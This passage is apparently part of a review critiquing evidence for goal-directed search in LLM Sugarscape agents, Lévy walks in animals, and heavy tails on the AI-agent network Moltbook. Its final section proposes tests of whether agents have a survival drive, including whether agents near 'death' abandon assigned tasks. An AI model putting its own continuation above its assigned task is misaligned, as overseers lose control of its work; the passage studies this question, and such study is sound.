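One way is to analyze each agent separately. All the agents run on the same model, so lasting differences between them have to come from what they read. If some agents are in places where staying is more attractive, each agent's own hazard could be flat. Few agents will have enough stays to show this, since Chu-Shore and colleagues found that mixtures easily pass for power laws in samples of 40. It would be better to fit all the agents at once, with a separate p for each, and compare this model with one in which the hazard falls, using stays kept out of both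 fits.

An agent's situation can also change from one stay to the next. The researcher should therefore group turns by the agent's energy and the food it can see, then check whether, within each group, the time already stayed still predicts when the agent leaves. The table shows how the hazard curve should look if only one explanation is true.

| Stays analyzed | Agents live in different places | Situations differ between stays | Notes reinforce staying |
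|---|---|---|---|
| All together | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Each agent separately | Flat | Falls | Falls |
| Each agent, with similar energy and visible food | Flat | Flat | Falls |
| All together, in a new run with notes cleared | Falls | Falls | Flat |

Matching on energy and food may miss something else that affects staying. *Event-Time Confounding Under Bursty Human Dynamics* (Iannelli, 2026) shows how serious this can be in a study of whether answers from AI chatbots lead people to search the web more. Iannelli inserted "inert timestamps" into users' records at moments when they had been browsing in a similar way but had received no AI answer. Searches also rose above their usual level after these moments, and the increase was 76% as large as the increase after real answers.

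When Iannelli used moments with a closely matched history as the baseline, the inert timestamps reproduced only 7% of the remaining increase. But no check could confirm that this comparison was unbiased, partly because the logs don't record what users intended.

The same control would work for claims about why agents stay, such as that they wait longer after receiving a message. The researcher would find moments when agents had similar energy, food and recent actions but no message, and measure how long they stayed from then on. If they stayed as long as agents that had received a message, the message probably wasn't the reason.

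LLM agents are easier to study in this respect than web users, because a log of complete prompts contains everything the model read. A researcher who suspects that a message or a low energy level keeps an agent in place can change only that line of the prompt and rerun the turn.

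## Does heavy-tailed movement show purposeful search?

A heavy tail of movement lengths can come from purposeful search, and biologists have often taken it as a sign of this, because occasional long movements can help an animal find scarce food. It can also come from the layout of the food or a mistake in the records, and a habit of walking straight ahead is enough to make long movements common. Masumori and Ikegami compared their agents' movements only with a random walk, and that comparison can't distinguish between these causes.

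### The Lévy foraging hypothesis

According to the Lévy foraging hypothesis, many organisms have evolved to move in Lévy walks because this is an efficient way to search. The review *Current status and future directions of Lévy walk research* explains that the basic advantage of a Lévy walk is less time spent returning to ground already covered.

The hypothesis rests largely on a model that Viswanathan and colleagues published in 1999. In the model, a searcher picks a random direction, travels in a straight line for a distance drawn from a power law, and then picks a new direction. Food is scattered at random, and the searcher notices it only within a short distance. Levernier, Textor and colleagues (2020) restate the model and dispute its main result in *Inverse square Lévy walks are not optimal search strategies for d≥2*.

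If the searcher can eat each item only once, its best plan is to keep going straight, because turning risks covering the same ground again. The 1999 paper's famous result, that the best exponent is α = 2, is for sparse food that reappears in the same place after the searcher finds it. The probability of a step is then inversely proportional to the square of its length, so researchers call this an inverse-square walk.

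Caramês, Matos and colleagues (2022), in *Lévy walkers inside spherical shells with absorbing boundaries*, explain that an α of 2 might be best because it balances two risks. A searcher that has just eaten is close to the target it found and far from all the others. If α is above 2, the searcher takes mostly short steps and wastes time backtracking, while an α below 2 makes its steps so long that it will probably move away from the nearby target.

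To calculate this, they drew a small circle for the nearby target and a large circle around it for all the others. The searcher starts just outside the small circle, and the search ends when it reaches either one. Let δ be the searcher's starting distance from the small circle, divided by that circle's radius. When δ is tiny, the typical step is tinier still and food is very sparse, the rate of success is proportional to

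δ^(−(α − 1)/2) for α below 2, and δ^(−(3 − α)/2) for α above 2.

If δ is 0.0001, the expression is about 100 near α = 2 but only 10 at α = 1.5 or 2.5. Caramês and colleagues called this the strongest formal result yet in favor of inverse-square walks, but said that nobody had rigorously proved the original claim in two or more dimensions.

Levernier and colleagues argue that the original claim is true on a line but false in two or more dimensions. Suppose food becomes 100 times rarer. On a line, a searcher with α = 2 then finds food 10 times less often, and one with α = 2.5 finds it about 32 times less often, so the advantage of α = 2 keeps growing as food gets scarcer. On a plane, both find it about 100 times less often, so the choice of α makes only a limited difference, however scarce food becomes. The best α there can be almost anywhere between 1 and 3, depending on details such as how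 far from its last meal the searcher starts again.

The two papers agree on more than their titles suggest. Levernier and colleagues also found that α = 2 was best on a plane when the searcher restarted right beside its last target and took tiny steps. They treat this as a special case, while Caramês and colleagues, three of whom also wrote the 1999 paper, consider it the most important case in practice.

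There may be other reasons to use an inverse-square walk. Guinard and Korman proved that it efficiently finds sparse targets of any size in a finite two-dimensional area, even when the searcher can detect them only intermittently (*Intermittent Inverse-Square Lévy Walks are Optimal for Finding Targets of All Sizes*, 2020). Walks with other exponents were inefficient at finding either large or small targets.

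The dispute affects what we can infer from a measured exponent. If 2 were the best exponent under most conditions, finding it in many species would suggest that natural selection for good searching had produced it. That evidence is much weaker if the best exponent depends on small details.

### Albatrosses on their nests

The most famous evidence for the hypothesis came from wandering albatrosses. In 1992, researchers on Bird Island, South Georgia, fitted five birds with leg loggers that recorded how much of each hour a bird spent sitting on the sea. *Levy flight search patterns of wandering albatrosses* (Viswanathan, Afanasyev and colleagues, 1996) counted every unbroken run of dry hours as a flight. This gave 363 flights from 19 trips, and the longest flight lasted 99 hours. On logarithmic axes, the distribution of flight durations formed a line with a slope of about 2.

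Eleven years later, Edwards, Phillips and colleagues (2007), in *Revisiting Lévy flight search patterns of wandering albatrosses, bumblebees and deer*, found that the longest "flights" were mostly time the birds had spent on the island before leaving. A bird sitting on its nest keeps its legs dry, so the logger couldn't distinguish nesting from flying. Satellite transmitters had also tracked the birds on six of the trips, and their data showed that first flights recorded as lasting between 23 and 69 hours had lasted five hours at most.

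For the other 13 trips, Edwards and colleagues removed the first and last dry periods. The longest remaining flight lasted 20 hours, and the points now formed a curve instead of a straight line. Five of the six people who wrote the 1996 paper also co-wrote this correction.

They then analyzed 1,416 flights by 20 birds from 2004, timed to within about 10 seconds. The longest lasted 14.9 hours. The durations fitted a gamma distribution with an exponential tail. Under this distribution, a bird that has already been flying for many hours has about a one-in-three chance of landing in each further hour, as expected if birds came across prey at random.

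Edwards and colleagues also rechecked earlier claims about deer and bumblebees and found no good evidence for a power law in either. An exponential fitted the deer data better, and those data recorded how long a deer spent cropping and processing food at one feeding site, not how it moved.

Humphries, Weimerskirch and colleagues (2012), in *Foraging success of biological Levy flights recorded in situ*, reanalyzed the older albatross data and studied wandering and black-browed albatrosses, using temperature loggers in the birds' stomachs to estimate what they caught. They concluded that albatrosses do show Lévy patterns after all and that these patterns help them find food. The support is only partial, however, because according to *Lévy patterns in seabirds are multifaceted describing both spatial and temporal patterning*, the power-law flight times appeared under specific conditions in which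 food was scarce.

This result fits the Lévy foraging hypothesis, which predicts that a Lévy walk should help when food is scarce. But at least one other explanation also predicts longer movements under scarcity, which makes the result weaker evidence.

### Spider monkeys and fruit trees

Spider monkeys in Mexico seemed to follow power laws in both their movements and their pauses. For *Lévy walk patterns in the foraging movements of spider monkeys (Ateles geoffroyi)*, Ramos-Fernández, Mateos and colleagues followed a different adult on each of 20 days in 1999 and recorded its position every five minutes. They reported an exponent of 2.18 for step lengths, which is close to the supposed optimum of 2, and 1.7 for waiting times.

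Both exponents came from fitting straight lines on logarithmic axes, a method that can give badly biased estimates. For steps, the straight-line fit had an R² of 0.89, compared with 0.79 for an exponential fit. The waiting times ranged only from about 10 minutes to two hours, which is little more than one order of magnitude.

The definition of a step also matters. The paper's summary describes a step as a continuous move in one direction, but the researchers measured the straight-line distance between positions five minutes apart. A monkey that traveled straight ahead for half an hour therefore made six steps, each no longer than the distance it could cover in five minutes. The exponent of 2.18 may reflect the monkeys' speed as much as how they chose where to go.

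Ramos-Fernández and colleagues suggested that the monkeys might remember where the fruit trees were instead of searching for them, or that the layout of the trees might produce the pattern. Some of the same researchers later tested this idea with a model. In *Lévy-like behaviour in deterministic models of intelligent agents exploring heterogeneous environments*, Boyer, Miramontes and Larralde (2009) simulated a forager that knows the size and position of every tree. It divides each unvisited tree's size by its distance, goes to the tree with the highest ratio, and repeats.

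The trees in the model stand at random, but their sizes follow a power law, as they often do in real forests. The forager's steps had an α of about 2.1 when the exponent for tree size was 3.1, and about 3 when the exponent was 4. Most steps were short, but an unusually large tree was sometimes worth a long trip. The forager moves with purpose but doesn't search, because it already knows where all the trees are.

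Power-law steps can arise even when all food sources have the same maximum size. *Scaling Mobility Patterns and Collective Movements* (Han, Zhou and Wang, 2010) simulates walkers on a 500 by 500 grid where food regrows in every cell up to the same maximum. At each step, a walker goes to the nearest full cell and eats everything there. With 100 walkers, the power-law exponent α fell from 3.3 to 2.2 as their consumption rose from 80% to 99% of what the grid could regrow.

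Their calculation for the limiting case, where the walkers eat food as fast as it grows, shows where the power law comes from. Suppose a share ρ of the cells still has food. The probability that the nearest food is at distance l is then about

2πρl · e^(−πρl²),

which has no heavy tail. As the walkers eat, ρ falls steadily from 1 toward 0 and typical distances grow. Averaging over all these values of ρ gives about 2/(πl³) for large l, a power law with α = 3. It is a mixture of ordinary distributions, like the ones that can produce power-law waiting times.

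This model also predicts more long movements when food is scarce. Humphries and colleagues' finding about scarcity therefore doesn't show whether the albatrosses followed a Lévy rule or had to fly farther to reach food.

Han and colleagues noticed that their walkers sometimes lined up and moved across the grid in bands, although no walker reacted directly to another. This happened only when food was barely sufficient. Masumori and Ikegami also report synchronized movement among their agents, and take it as a sign that distinct social groups had formed. But agents that follow the same food could move together without forming a group.

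A single rule can also produce power laws in both steps and pauses, as in the monkey study. In *A Simple Walk Model for Reproducing Power Laws in Human mobility* (Shinohara, Morita and colleagues, 2025), a walker repeatedly aims for a point near its home but lands somewhere on a line through that point, perpendicular to its direction of approach, so it sometimes ends up far away. The exponent was about 1.0 for its steps and about 1.44 for its waiting times, although no rule in the model contains a power law. These exponents don't match those of real people very well, so the model is not yet a good explanation of human travel.

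### Walking straight ahead

An agent that keeps going in roughly the same direction can make more long movements than a simple random walker, even if the distribution of its movement lengths has no heavy tail. Biologists call this kind of movement a persistent or correlated random walk.

Let c be the average cosine of the angle between one step and the next. It is 1 for a walker that never turns and 0 for one with no preferred direction. If each turn is independent of the last and left turns are as common as right turns, the average cosine of the angle between two steps k apart is c^k. Adding up these correlations over a long walk of n steps, each one cell long, gives a mean squared distance from the start of about

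n(1 + 2c + 2c² + 2c³ + …) = n(1 + c)/(1 − c).

Without persistence, the mean squared distance is n, so persistence multiplies it by (1 + c)/(1 − c) in the long run. With c = 0.8, this factor is 9, so the walker typically ends up √9 = 3 times as far away.

On a grid with four directions, c is the chance of going straight minus the chance of turning back. A walker that goes straight 80% of the time and otherwise turns left or right has a c of 0.8. One that never turns back and chooses equally among the other three directions has a c of 1/3, which doubles the mean squared distance. The table shows how often each kind of walker makes long straight runs.

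| Walker | c | Runs longer than 3 steps | Runs longer than 5 steps | Runs longer than 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased random walk | 0 | 1.6% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| Never turns back | 0.33 | 3.7% | 0.4% | 0.002% |
| Goes straight on 80% of the time | 0.8 | 51% | 33% | 11% |

All three walkers have geometric run lengths, so none is a Lévy walker, and none has a goal. The persistent walker still makes runs of more than 10 steps about 100,000 times as often as the unbiased one. An LLM agent could easily be persistent, for example because it reads in its last note that it is heading east.

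The sampling interval also changes the comparison. After one step on an unlimited grid, the walker with c = 0.8 is as far from its starting point as a random walker. After 10 steps it is typically 2.3 times as far away, and after 100 steps 2.9 times. Comparing positions 10 steps apart will therefore produce a different curve from comparing them 100 steps apart, even with the same log.

Pooling the paths of different individuals can have a similar effect. Petrovskii, Mashanova and Jansen studied black bean aphids in *Variation in individual walking behaviour creates the impression of a Lévy flight* (2011). Each aphid moved much like an ordinary random walker, but some moved much farther than others, so their pooled paths looked like a Lévy walk. Petrovskii and colleagues note that telling this kind of variation apart from individual Lévy walks takes more data than researchers have for most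 species.

### Searching in two modes

Many animals search a small area closely, travel quickly to another area, and search again. Biologists call this intermittent search. In the usual model, animals switch between searching and traveling at constant rates, so the durations of neither follow a power law. The resulting path, with clusters of short moves joined by long ones, can still closely resemble a Lévy walk.

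Lencastre, Bystryk and colleagues (2025), in *The dynamical law behind eye movements*, tried to tell the two models apart in human eye movements. They gave 120 people three minutes each to find a hidden image on a screen of randomly colored pixels. Both models fitted the gaze paths well, with R² values close to 1, but intermittent search fitted better for 110 of the 120 people.

The usual measure of spread, the mean squared displacement, couldn't distinguish Lévy walks from intermittent searches. Lencastre and colleagues therefore added the average fourth power of displacement, which depends more on rare large movements. On 1,000 artificial paths of each type, the combined method correctly identified 996 Lévy walks and 980 intermittent searches.

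Shailendra Bhandari and colleagues used this method in *Evolutionary foraging in grids* (September 2026), where they evolved simulated foragers on grids whose food did not grow back. Each forager inherited a list of 30 possible step lengths, along with lists of speeds and turning angles. For about half of its decisions, it followed a different rule and headed for the nearest food within sensing range, or in a random direction if there was none. Foragers that gathered food efficiently and rarely revisited places had more offspring.

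After 1,500 generations, most of the inherited steps were short, with a few long ones. A Lévy model fitted the paths well, with an average R² above 0.9 in nearly every condition. The lowest value was 0.89, on the largest grid with the most tightly clustered food. An intermittent search model fitted better, with an R² above 0.99 in every condition, even after adjusting for its extra parameter. It was also the better fit in all 30 independent runs on the medium-sized grid.

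The Lévy model fit the movement of foragers on evenly scattered food with an R² of 0.97 or more, so a researcher who tested no other model might have accepted it. Bhandari and colleagues compared only two models, so intermittent search may not be the right explanation either.

The result also counts against using Lévy walks as a test for purposeful search. Selection in this simulation directly rewarded efficient foraging, but the foragers didn't evolve strict Lévy walks.

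### Better baselines for the Sugarscape agents

Masumori and Ikegami inferred goal-directed exploration because their agents made more long movements than a random walk, but a walker that merely avoids turning back would also make more of them.

The Lévy foraging hypothesis doesn't support the inference either. It applies to searchers that can't see their food and rarely find any, whereas the prompt lists the relative position of every energy source in view. Food also seems to have been plentiful. The best agent reached nearly 3,000 units in 200 steps, and each source is worth 50 units, so it must have found about 60 sources, or one every three or four steps. On a 30 by 30 grid, a straight run can't exceed 29 steps unless the edges wrap around, so a power law could hold over only a narrow range of run lengths.

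A better test would run several simple programs on the same grid, with the same starting positions and food as the LLM agents, and measure their movement the same way.

| Baseline | How it moves | What it would mean if the LLM agents moved differently |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased random walk | Equal chance of each direction | Their steps are not independent and equally likely in all directions |
| Persistent walk | Same chances of going straight, turning and reversing as the LLM agents | Something besides their last direction affects their movement |
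| Nearest visible food | Steps toward the nearest food in view, otherwise follows the persistent walk | They don't simply go to the nearest food they can see |

The nearest-food program is the most important of these. Each meal removes the closest food, so the program has to keep moving and may travel far without any plan to explore. Han and colleagues' results suggest that such a rule can even produce power-law steps, but their walkers could see the whole grid. A Sugarscape agent sees only a few cells, so someone would have to run the program to find out how it moves.

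If the LLM agents moved like this program, that would also explain why the different models had similar distance distributions. All the models read the same kind of food list, and going to the nearest item is a simple rule.

If the agents differed from the program, it would matter how they differed. An agent that passed up nearby food to reach a richer area might be planning ahead, but one that ignored food because it kept repeating an old note would also differ from the program.

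Researchers can also test for goal-directed movement without fitting a distribution, by counting how often a move brings the agent closer to the nearest visible food. If the food is due east, one of the four possible moves brings the agent closer, and if it is diagonal, two do. A random walker would therefore move closer between 25% and 50% of the time, while an agent that heads for food would do so almost every time.

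The comparison with area-restricted search needs a similar control. Agents in a rich area may stay close by only because they can see more food there. To show that a recent meal itself makes an agent search more closely, a researcher would have to compare turns soon after a meal with turns long after one, keeping the visible food the same.

### Heading for food and wanting to survive

An agent that clearly heads for food might still have no survival drive. The nearest-food program would pass a test of whether it moves closer to food almost perfectly, but it is only a few lines of code that contain no information about energy or death. It would walk toward food the same way whether it was starving or had thousands of units of energy in reserve.

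One of Masumori and Ikegami's later experiments shows that agents can keep moving when survival doesn't require it. The grid had two areas rich in food. Agents running on GPT-4.1-mini settled down once they had plenty of energy and could no longer reproduce, but agents running on GPT-4o kept roaming. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o has "persistent exploration drives independent of immediate survival needs".

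If that is right, the roaming is not evidence of a survival drive. Moving uses twice as much energy as staying put, so these agents used energy on travel they did not need. To link movement to survival, a researcher would at least have to show that agents with the same food in view move differently when their energy is low.

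## What do power laws in large groups of AI agents show?

The Sugarscape runs were probably too short to show which curves the agents' behavior follows. Two newer datasets are large enough to fit curves properly: the posts and comments on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and the logs of about 98,000 runs in which teams of agents worked on tasks together. Both datasets have heavy tails, and the rules and tasks that people gave the agents may explain much of this in each case.

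### Comments on Moltbook

Moltbook, which opened in January 2026, is a site like Reddit where AI agents write posts in topic communities, comment on them and vote. People set up the agents using a program called OpenClaw, but only the agents are supposed to post. For *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) collected about 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments from the site's first eight months.

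The number of comments per post had a heavy tail, with α = 2.22 among posts with at least 100 comments. In the launch period, the tail was consistent with a pure power law with α near 2. Over the full eight months, a lognormal or a power law with an exponential cutoff fit better. De Marzo and colleagues conclude that some of the early regularities were temporary. Sample size may also have contributed, as with the Chilean phone records, which were consistent with a power law only in smaller samples. Fitting a random subset of the full data, no larger than the launch sample, would help distinguish between the two explanations.

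The fit excludes 33,578 posts that spam bots had flooded with comments. These were 0.8% of all posts but held about half of the stored comments, so the exponent may depend heavily on what counts as spam. Flooded posts often had 505, 1,005 or 1,505 comments, partly because the site limits how fast a program can post.

De Marzo and colleagues also compared each thread's depth, the length of its longest chain of replies, with its width, the largest number of comments at any one level. They divided both by the square root of n, the number of comments, and found that depth fell almost in inverse proportion to width. A critical branching process, in which each comment draws one reply on average and depth and width both grow as n^0.5, gives the same relation.

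Completely flat threads also give this relation. If all n comments reply directly to the post, the depth is 1 and the width is n, so their product is n. De Marzo and colleagues therefore measured how depth and width each grew. Depth grew as n^0.1 and width as n^1.1. In a critical process, both would double when a thread becomes four times as long. With the measured exponents, width grows about 4.6-fold and depth by only 15%. The data cover a narrow range, 25 to 99 comments per thread, but the difference is large enough to count strongly against a critical process in that range.

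### Agents on a timer

OpenClaw has a scheduler that wakes an agent every 30 minutes by default and starts a checklist of recurring tasks. An agent that has joined Moltbook then downloads an instruction file from the site and follows it, looking at the feed and then perhaps commenting or posting. Moltbook's operators can therefore change what thousands of agents do by editing one file.

*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) compared archived copies of these files with 1.3 million posts from the site's first 40 days. In 91.4% of threads with comments, the original poster never commented. Only 3.3% of the links between agents were mutual, compared with 22% to 60% on human platforms. Until about March 1, the checklist had no step for reading replies to one's own posts.

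Some changes to the files had large effects. On February 8, the site limited what new agents could do in their first 24 hours, and the average newcomer's first-day actions fell from 32.9 to 4.0. Around March 1, a redesigned checklist added the line "Do NOT post just because it's been a while", and daily posts fell by 48%. That line may not explain the whole fall, because daily posts had jumped from about 12,000 to 32,000 after another set of changes a few days earlier, and some of that surge might have faded anyway.

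The new checklist also made replying to activity on one's own posts the top priority. But authors took part in about 13% of threads both before and after the change, though the data cover only the first four days after it.

The checklist may not explain every unusual pattern. On Reddit, a post's upvotes grow roughly in proportion to its comments. On Moltbook, De Marzo and colleagues found that a post with ten times as many comments had only about six times as many upvotes. For the first month, the checklist had a step for commenting but none for upvoting. The missing step would not explain the difference if it made agents equally reluctant to upvote every post, because large and small threads would lose the same share of their votes and upvotes would still grow in proportion to comments. De Marzo and colleagues tested four other explanations, including downvotes and the author's reputation,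 rejected them all, and left the cause open.

### Gaps between posts

If an agent acts at random moments at a constant rate, its actions follow a Poisson process and the gaps between them follow an exponential distribution. Zerhoudi and colleagues pooled 545,833 gaps from the 100 most active agents, fitted a single exponential and found a Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance of 0.42. They rejected the Poisson process and concluded that the agents act in bursts, probably because scripts send their actions in batches.

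The test can't support that conclusion, because the agents act at different rates and a mixture of different exponentials isn't exponential. Suppose half of the gaps came from memoryless agents that act once a second on average, and half from memoryless agents that act once every 100 seconds on average. The distance from a single fitted exponential would then be about 0.43. The pool would also have too many very short gaps and too heavy a tail for an exponential, as the real one does. Dividing each agent's gaps by that agent's average before pooling would remove this problem.

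Zerhoudi and colleagues also calculated the coefficient of variation of each agent's gaps. They called an agent irregular if its coefficient was 0.7 or more, and 99 of the 100 agents were. An exponential distribution has a coefficient of 1, so memoryless agents would count as irregular too.

The very short gaps are better evidence of scripts. About 26% of the gaps were shorter than one second, which leaves little time to read a post and write a reply. But a few accounts may have produced most of these short gaps. The most active agent took 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, so it alone must account for at least a fifth of the gaps under one second.

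Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used the same measure on 9,838 agents and interpreted high values in nearly the opposite way. Li argues that an agent that follows its timer should post regularly, so irregular posting suggests that a person is prompting it. Li classed agents below 0.5 as autonomous and agents above 1 as human-influenced. The median was 1.08, and 54.8% of agents fell in the human-influenced group.

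However, an agent can look irregular without any human prompting. If it posts with probability p at each check, its coefficient of variation is √(1 − p), which is below 0.5 only if the agent posts at more than three-quarters of its checks. The table also includes two events from the two weeks that Li studied: a 44-hour shutdown of the site, and a February 5 change in the site's instructions from checking every four hours to checking every 30 minutes.

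| Agent with no human prompting | Coefficient of variation | Li's class | Zerhoudi and colleagues' class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts at 9 in 10 checks | 0.32 | Autonomous | Moderate |
| Posts at half of its checks | 0.71 | Unclear | Irregular |
| Posts at 1 in 10 checks | 0.95 | Unclear | Irregular |
| Posts every four hours for two weeks, except during the shutdown | 1.02 | Human-influenced | Irregular |
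| Posts every four hours for a week, then every half hour for a week | 1.24 | Human-influenced | Irregular |

The fourth row counts the shutdown as one long gap, so it would not apply if a researcher left that gap out.

Li uses the shutdown to check the method. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the site reopened, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. But owners had to log every agent in again, so a quick return may show only that the owner was paying attention. A person can restart an agent without telling it what to post.

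The timer is also hard to see in the site's overall activity. Eziz (2026), in *Fast Response or Silence*, looked for a four-hour cycle in the first week and found almost no sign of one. Agents may still have followed their timers, because the rhythms of agents that start at different times can cancel out. Eziz also found that replies came within seconds or not at all, and suggests that the site's ranking of posts, limits on activity or batches of scheduled actions could have caused this.

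### Heavy tails without preferences

Several researchers doubt that heavy tails on a site like Moltbook reveal much about the agents. Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, studied the site's first three and a half days and found a heavy tail in posts and comments per agent, with α = 1.70. Holtz argues that such patterns are familiar from human networks but not specific to them, since they can arise from general properties of networks and from a platform's design. Other details looked less human, such as the 93.5% of comments that received no reply and the 34.1% of messages that were exact copies of others.

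A null model can help separate some of these causes. In *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, Hou and Ji (2026) randomly rewired the reply network without changing how many agents each agent replied to and received replies from. The real network was more clustered than the rewired ones, so differences in activity alone don't explain the clustering. But the rewiring preserves the heavy tails, so this null model can't explain where they come from. Hou and Ji acknowledge that some patterns may come from the site's design and from prompts written by people.

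A different null model produced the tail itself. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) studied 1,201 accounts that AI agents had used to write on a public wiki. The wiki had no index, so agents found pages mainly through a list of recent edits. In the model, an agent that needs another page to write on creates one 26% of the time. Otherwise, it picks one of the last 100 edits at random and writes on the page that edit changed.

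Each edit moves a page back to the top of the list, which makes the page more likely to come up again. In the model, 2.8% of pages had at least 20 different writers and 0.5% had at least 40, compared with real shares of 3.1% and 0.7%. No agent in the model has a goal or prefers one page to another.

The model takes the number of edits and pages per agent from the real data, so it explains why writers gathered on certain pages but not why some agents wrote more than others. It would also need changes to apply to Moltbook, where votes can affect which posts agents see.

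### "Intellectual elites"

The second large body of data comes from Venkatesh and Cui's *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (2026). They gave teams of 8 to 512 agents tasks in coding, planning, reasoning and question answering, mostly using GPT-4o-mini. An agent could revise another's claim, contradict it, merge several claims or delegate part of the work. Each of these actions is an event, and a cascade is all the activity that follows from one starting claim. The runs produced more than 1.5 million events and cascades.

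Venkatesh and Cui fitted the data by maximum likelihood and compared rival distributions, which Masumori and Ikegami do not report doing. A truncated power law fitted significantly better than a lognormal or a pure power law for all five quantities Venkatesh and Cui measured.

| Quantity | α | x_min | Largest value | Largest value ÷ x_min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated subtasks | 2.28 | 5 | 118 | 24 |
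| Successive revisions | 2.41 | 4 | 74 | 19 |
| Agents contradicting one claim | 2.16 | 4 | 83 | 21 |
| Claims merged at once | 2.71 | 3 | 33 | 11 |
| Events in a whole cascade | 2.22 | 8 | 1,320 | 165 |

Only the last quantity covers two orders of magnitude, and its numbers are hard to reconcile. The fitted curve for GPT-4o-mini has an exponential cutoff at 57 events. With that cutoff, a tail of 123,400 cascades would probably contain none with more than 400 events, yet the largest had 1,320.

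The separate fits for different tasks and team layouts are also surprisingly regular. Venkatesh and Cui list 64 exponents, one for each combination of four quantities, four kinds of task and four layouts. Switching from a chain of agents to a star lowers α by exactly 0.16 in all 16 comparisons, and the other differences between layouts and tasks are just as constant. Separate fits to samples of this size should vary by a few hundredths by chance. They don't explain the pattern, so someone should refit the original logs before relying on these exponents. The exponents range from 1.82 to 3.07, slightly outside the range of 2 to 3 that Venkatesh and Cui describe as universal across conditions.

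The "elites" are the agents that contribute most. In teams of 512, the busiest tenth of agents did 29% of the work. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every agent contributes equally, rose from 0.20 in teams of eight to 0.39 in teams of 512.

Venkatesh and Cui compare these shares with perfect equality, but chance alone would make identical agents contribute unequally. If 512 identical agents contributed at random, twice each on average, the Gini coefficient would also be about 0.39 and the busiest tenth would do about 24% of the work. With more contributions per agent, chance would produce less inequality. The paper doesn't give the number of contributions per agent, so readers can't tell whether the inequality exceeds what chance would produce. Even if it does, "intellectual" is a strong word for it, because all the agents in a team run on the same model.

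### Tasks, routes and token limits

The experiment's design could have produced some of the large cascades, because larger teams had more to discuss as well as more members. A program generated more tasks for larger teams to keep everyone busy. One formula in the appendix gives 5 tasks for a team of eight and 105 for a team of 512, while another gives 4 and 58.

The instructions given to agents in Venkatesh and Cui's study encourage the events that it counts, though they don't fix the size of a cascade. Venkatesh and Cui say that the program set only the workload and left the agents to coordinate as they wished. But the subtasks generated in their worked example include "Refine top candidates", under which the agents revise claims, and "Integrate reasoning into final answer", under which they merge them. All agents also share a prompt with instructions to correct errors in each other's work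 and build on useful reasoning.

The layout of a team determines whose claims an agent can see. With GPT-4o-mini, the busiest tenth of agents did 17% of the work in a chain, where agents talk only to their neighbors, and 32% in a star, where messages pass through a central agent. The share was also 32% when every agent could talk to every other, so a central position can't fully explain the concentration. In that case, the cause may be that everyone can see and respond to the same few claims.

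Token limits may explain why merges stayed small. Each agent could read 4,000 tokens at a time and write up to 1,000, so after its instructions it had room for fewer than four full-length replies. An agent merging 33 claims would have about 120 tokens for each. Venkatesh and Cui attribute the cutoff in their curves partly to such limits. The limits could also help explain what they call an integration bottleneck, in which large teams produce many new claims but combine relatively few of them. A test with a longer context window would show how much of the bottleneck remains.

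Venkatesh and Cui report that the largest cascade grew roughly as the number of agents to the power 0.85, close to the 0.82 that they calculate from α. The calculation doesn't require agents to behave differently in larger teams, because with 64 times as many draws from the same power law, the largest value is typically about 30 times as big. However, it assumes a power law without a fixed cutoff, and they had found that a truncated power law fitted better.

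The study's intervention is stronger evidence than the curves. When a cascade had grown for a while with too little merging, a program made the agents combine their current claims before continuing. Success rates rose by 2% to 12% relative to the ordinary runs, with the largest gains in planning tasks where many agents could communicate. This suggests that too little merging was holding the teams back. Showing that the timing mattered would also require a comparison with teams that merged just as often, but at fixed or random times.

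### Attention, rules and workload

Even a power law that fits imperfectly can be useful to someone running a large group of agents. On Moltbook, the 0.49% of posts with at least 100 comments received about 62% of all comments, though many of those comments were probably spam. A moderator could cover much of the site's discussion by checking those threads first. Attention also faded predictably. In De Marzo and colleagues' data, the percentage growth in a post's comments fell roughly in inverse proportion to the post's age, and the pattern was similar for posts from seven different months.

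Comparing behavior before and after a rule change can show which patterns depend on the platform. If a new posting limit changes the tail, the old exponent was at least partly a result of the old rules. When a team of agents produces a heavy tail, a budget based on the average cascade could run out if one cascade grows to hundreds of events, whether the curve is a power law or a lognormal.

None of this requires a claim about what an individual agent wants. Comments per post and events per cascade are totals across many agents. A post's 1,000 comments may come from 1,000 agents that each visited once.

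## What evidence would support a claim that an agent has a drive?

Behavioral scientists test for a drive by changing an animal's situation and checking whether its behavior changes as expected if the animal has the drive. They rarely infer a drive from observation alone. A rat that presses a lever for food may be hungry or pressing out of habit, and it can press about as often in either case.

### How to test for a drive

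In one test, researchers withhold food from some rats and let others eat their fill. If the rats press a lever for food because they are hungry, the deprived ones should press more. Researchers can also require more presses per pellet or add a mild shock, and see how much a rat will put up with to get food.

A devaluation test distinguishes wanting from habit. Researchers train a rat to press a lever for one kind of food, then pair that food with illness so that the rat no longer wants it. They then return the rat to the lever without delivering any food. A rat that pressed to get the food now presses less, while a rat that pressed out of habit keeps pressing. Researchers can also move the rat to a new setting, such as a maze, and see whether it still works for food there.

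Someone could run similar tests on the Sugarscape agents.

| Test | Change | What a survival drive predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Deprivation | Start agents with 20 or 500 units of energy | Agents work harder for energy when they have 20 |
| Price | Make agents abandon an assigned task to get energy | Agents close to death give up the task |
| Devaluation | Announce that agents no longer need energy to live | Agents lose interest in energy |
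| Transfer | Replace the grid with an office where the agent's budget is running out | Agents still put staying active first |

Passing one of these tests isn't enough. A short script that moves an agent toward food whenever its energy drops below 50 would respond to deprivation but keep collecting food after the announcement. An LLM agent might pass both tests without having a drive, because it receives its energy level and the announcement as text and can respond sensibly to text. The price and transfer tests are therefore more informative for LLM agents.

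In *Of Mice and Machines*, Han, Espinosa and colleagues (2025) studied what mice do when getting water is risky. Eight water-deprived mice had to cross an arena to reach water while a robot chased them. A mouse that let the robot get within 27.5 cm risked a blast of air. The threat didn't stop the mice from reaching the water uncaught in 86% of runs, but they moved cautiously. About 70% of their paths kept close to the walls, and in about 28% of runs they barely moved at first.

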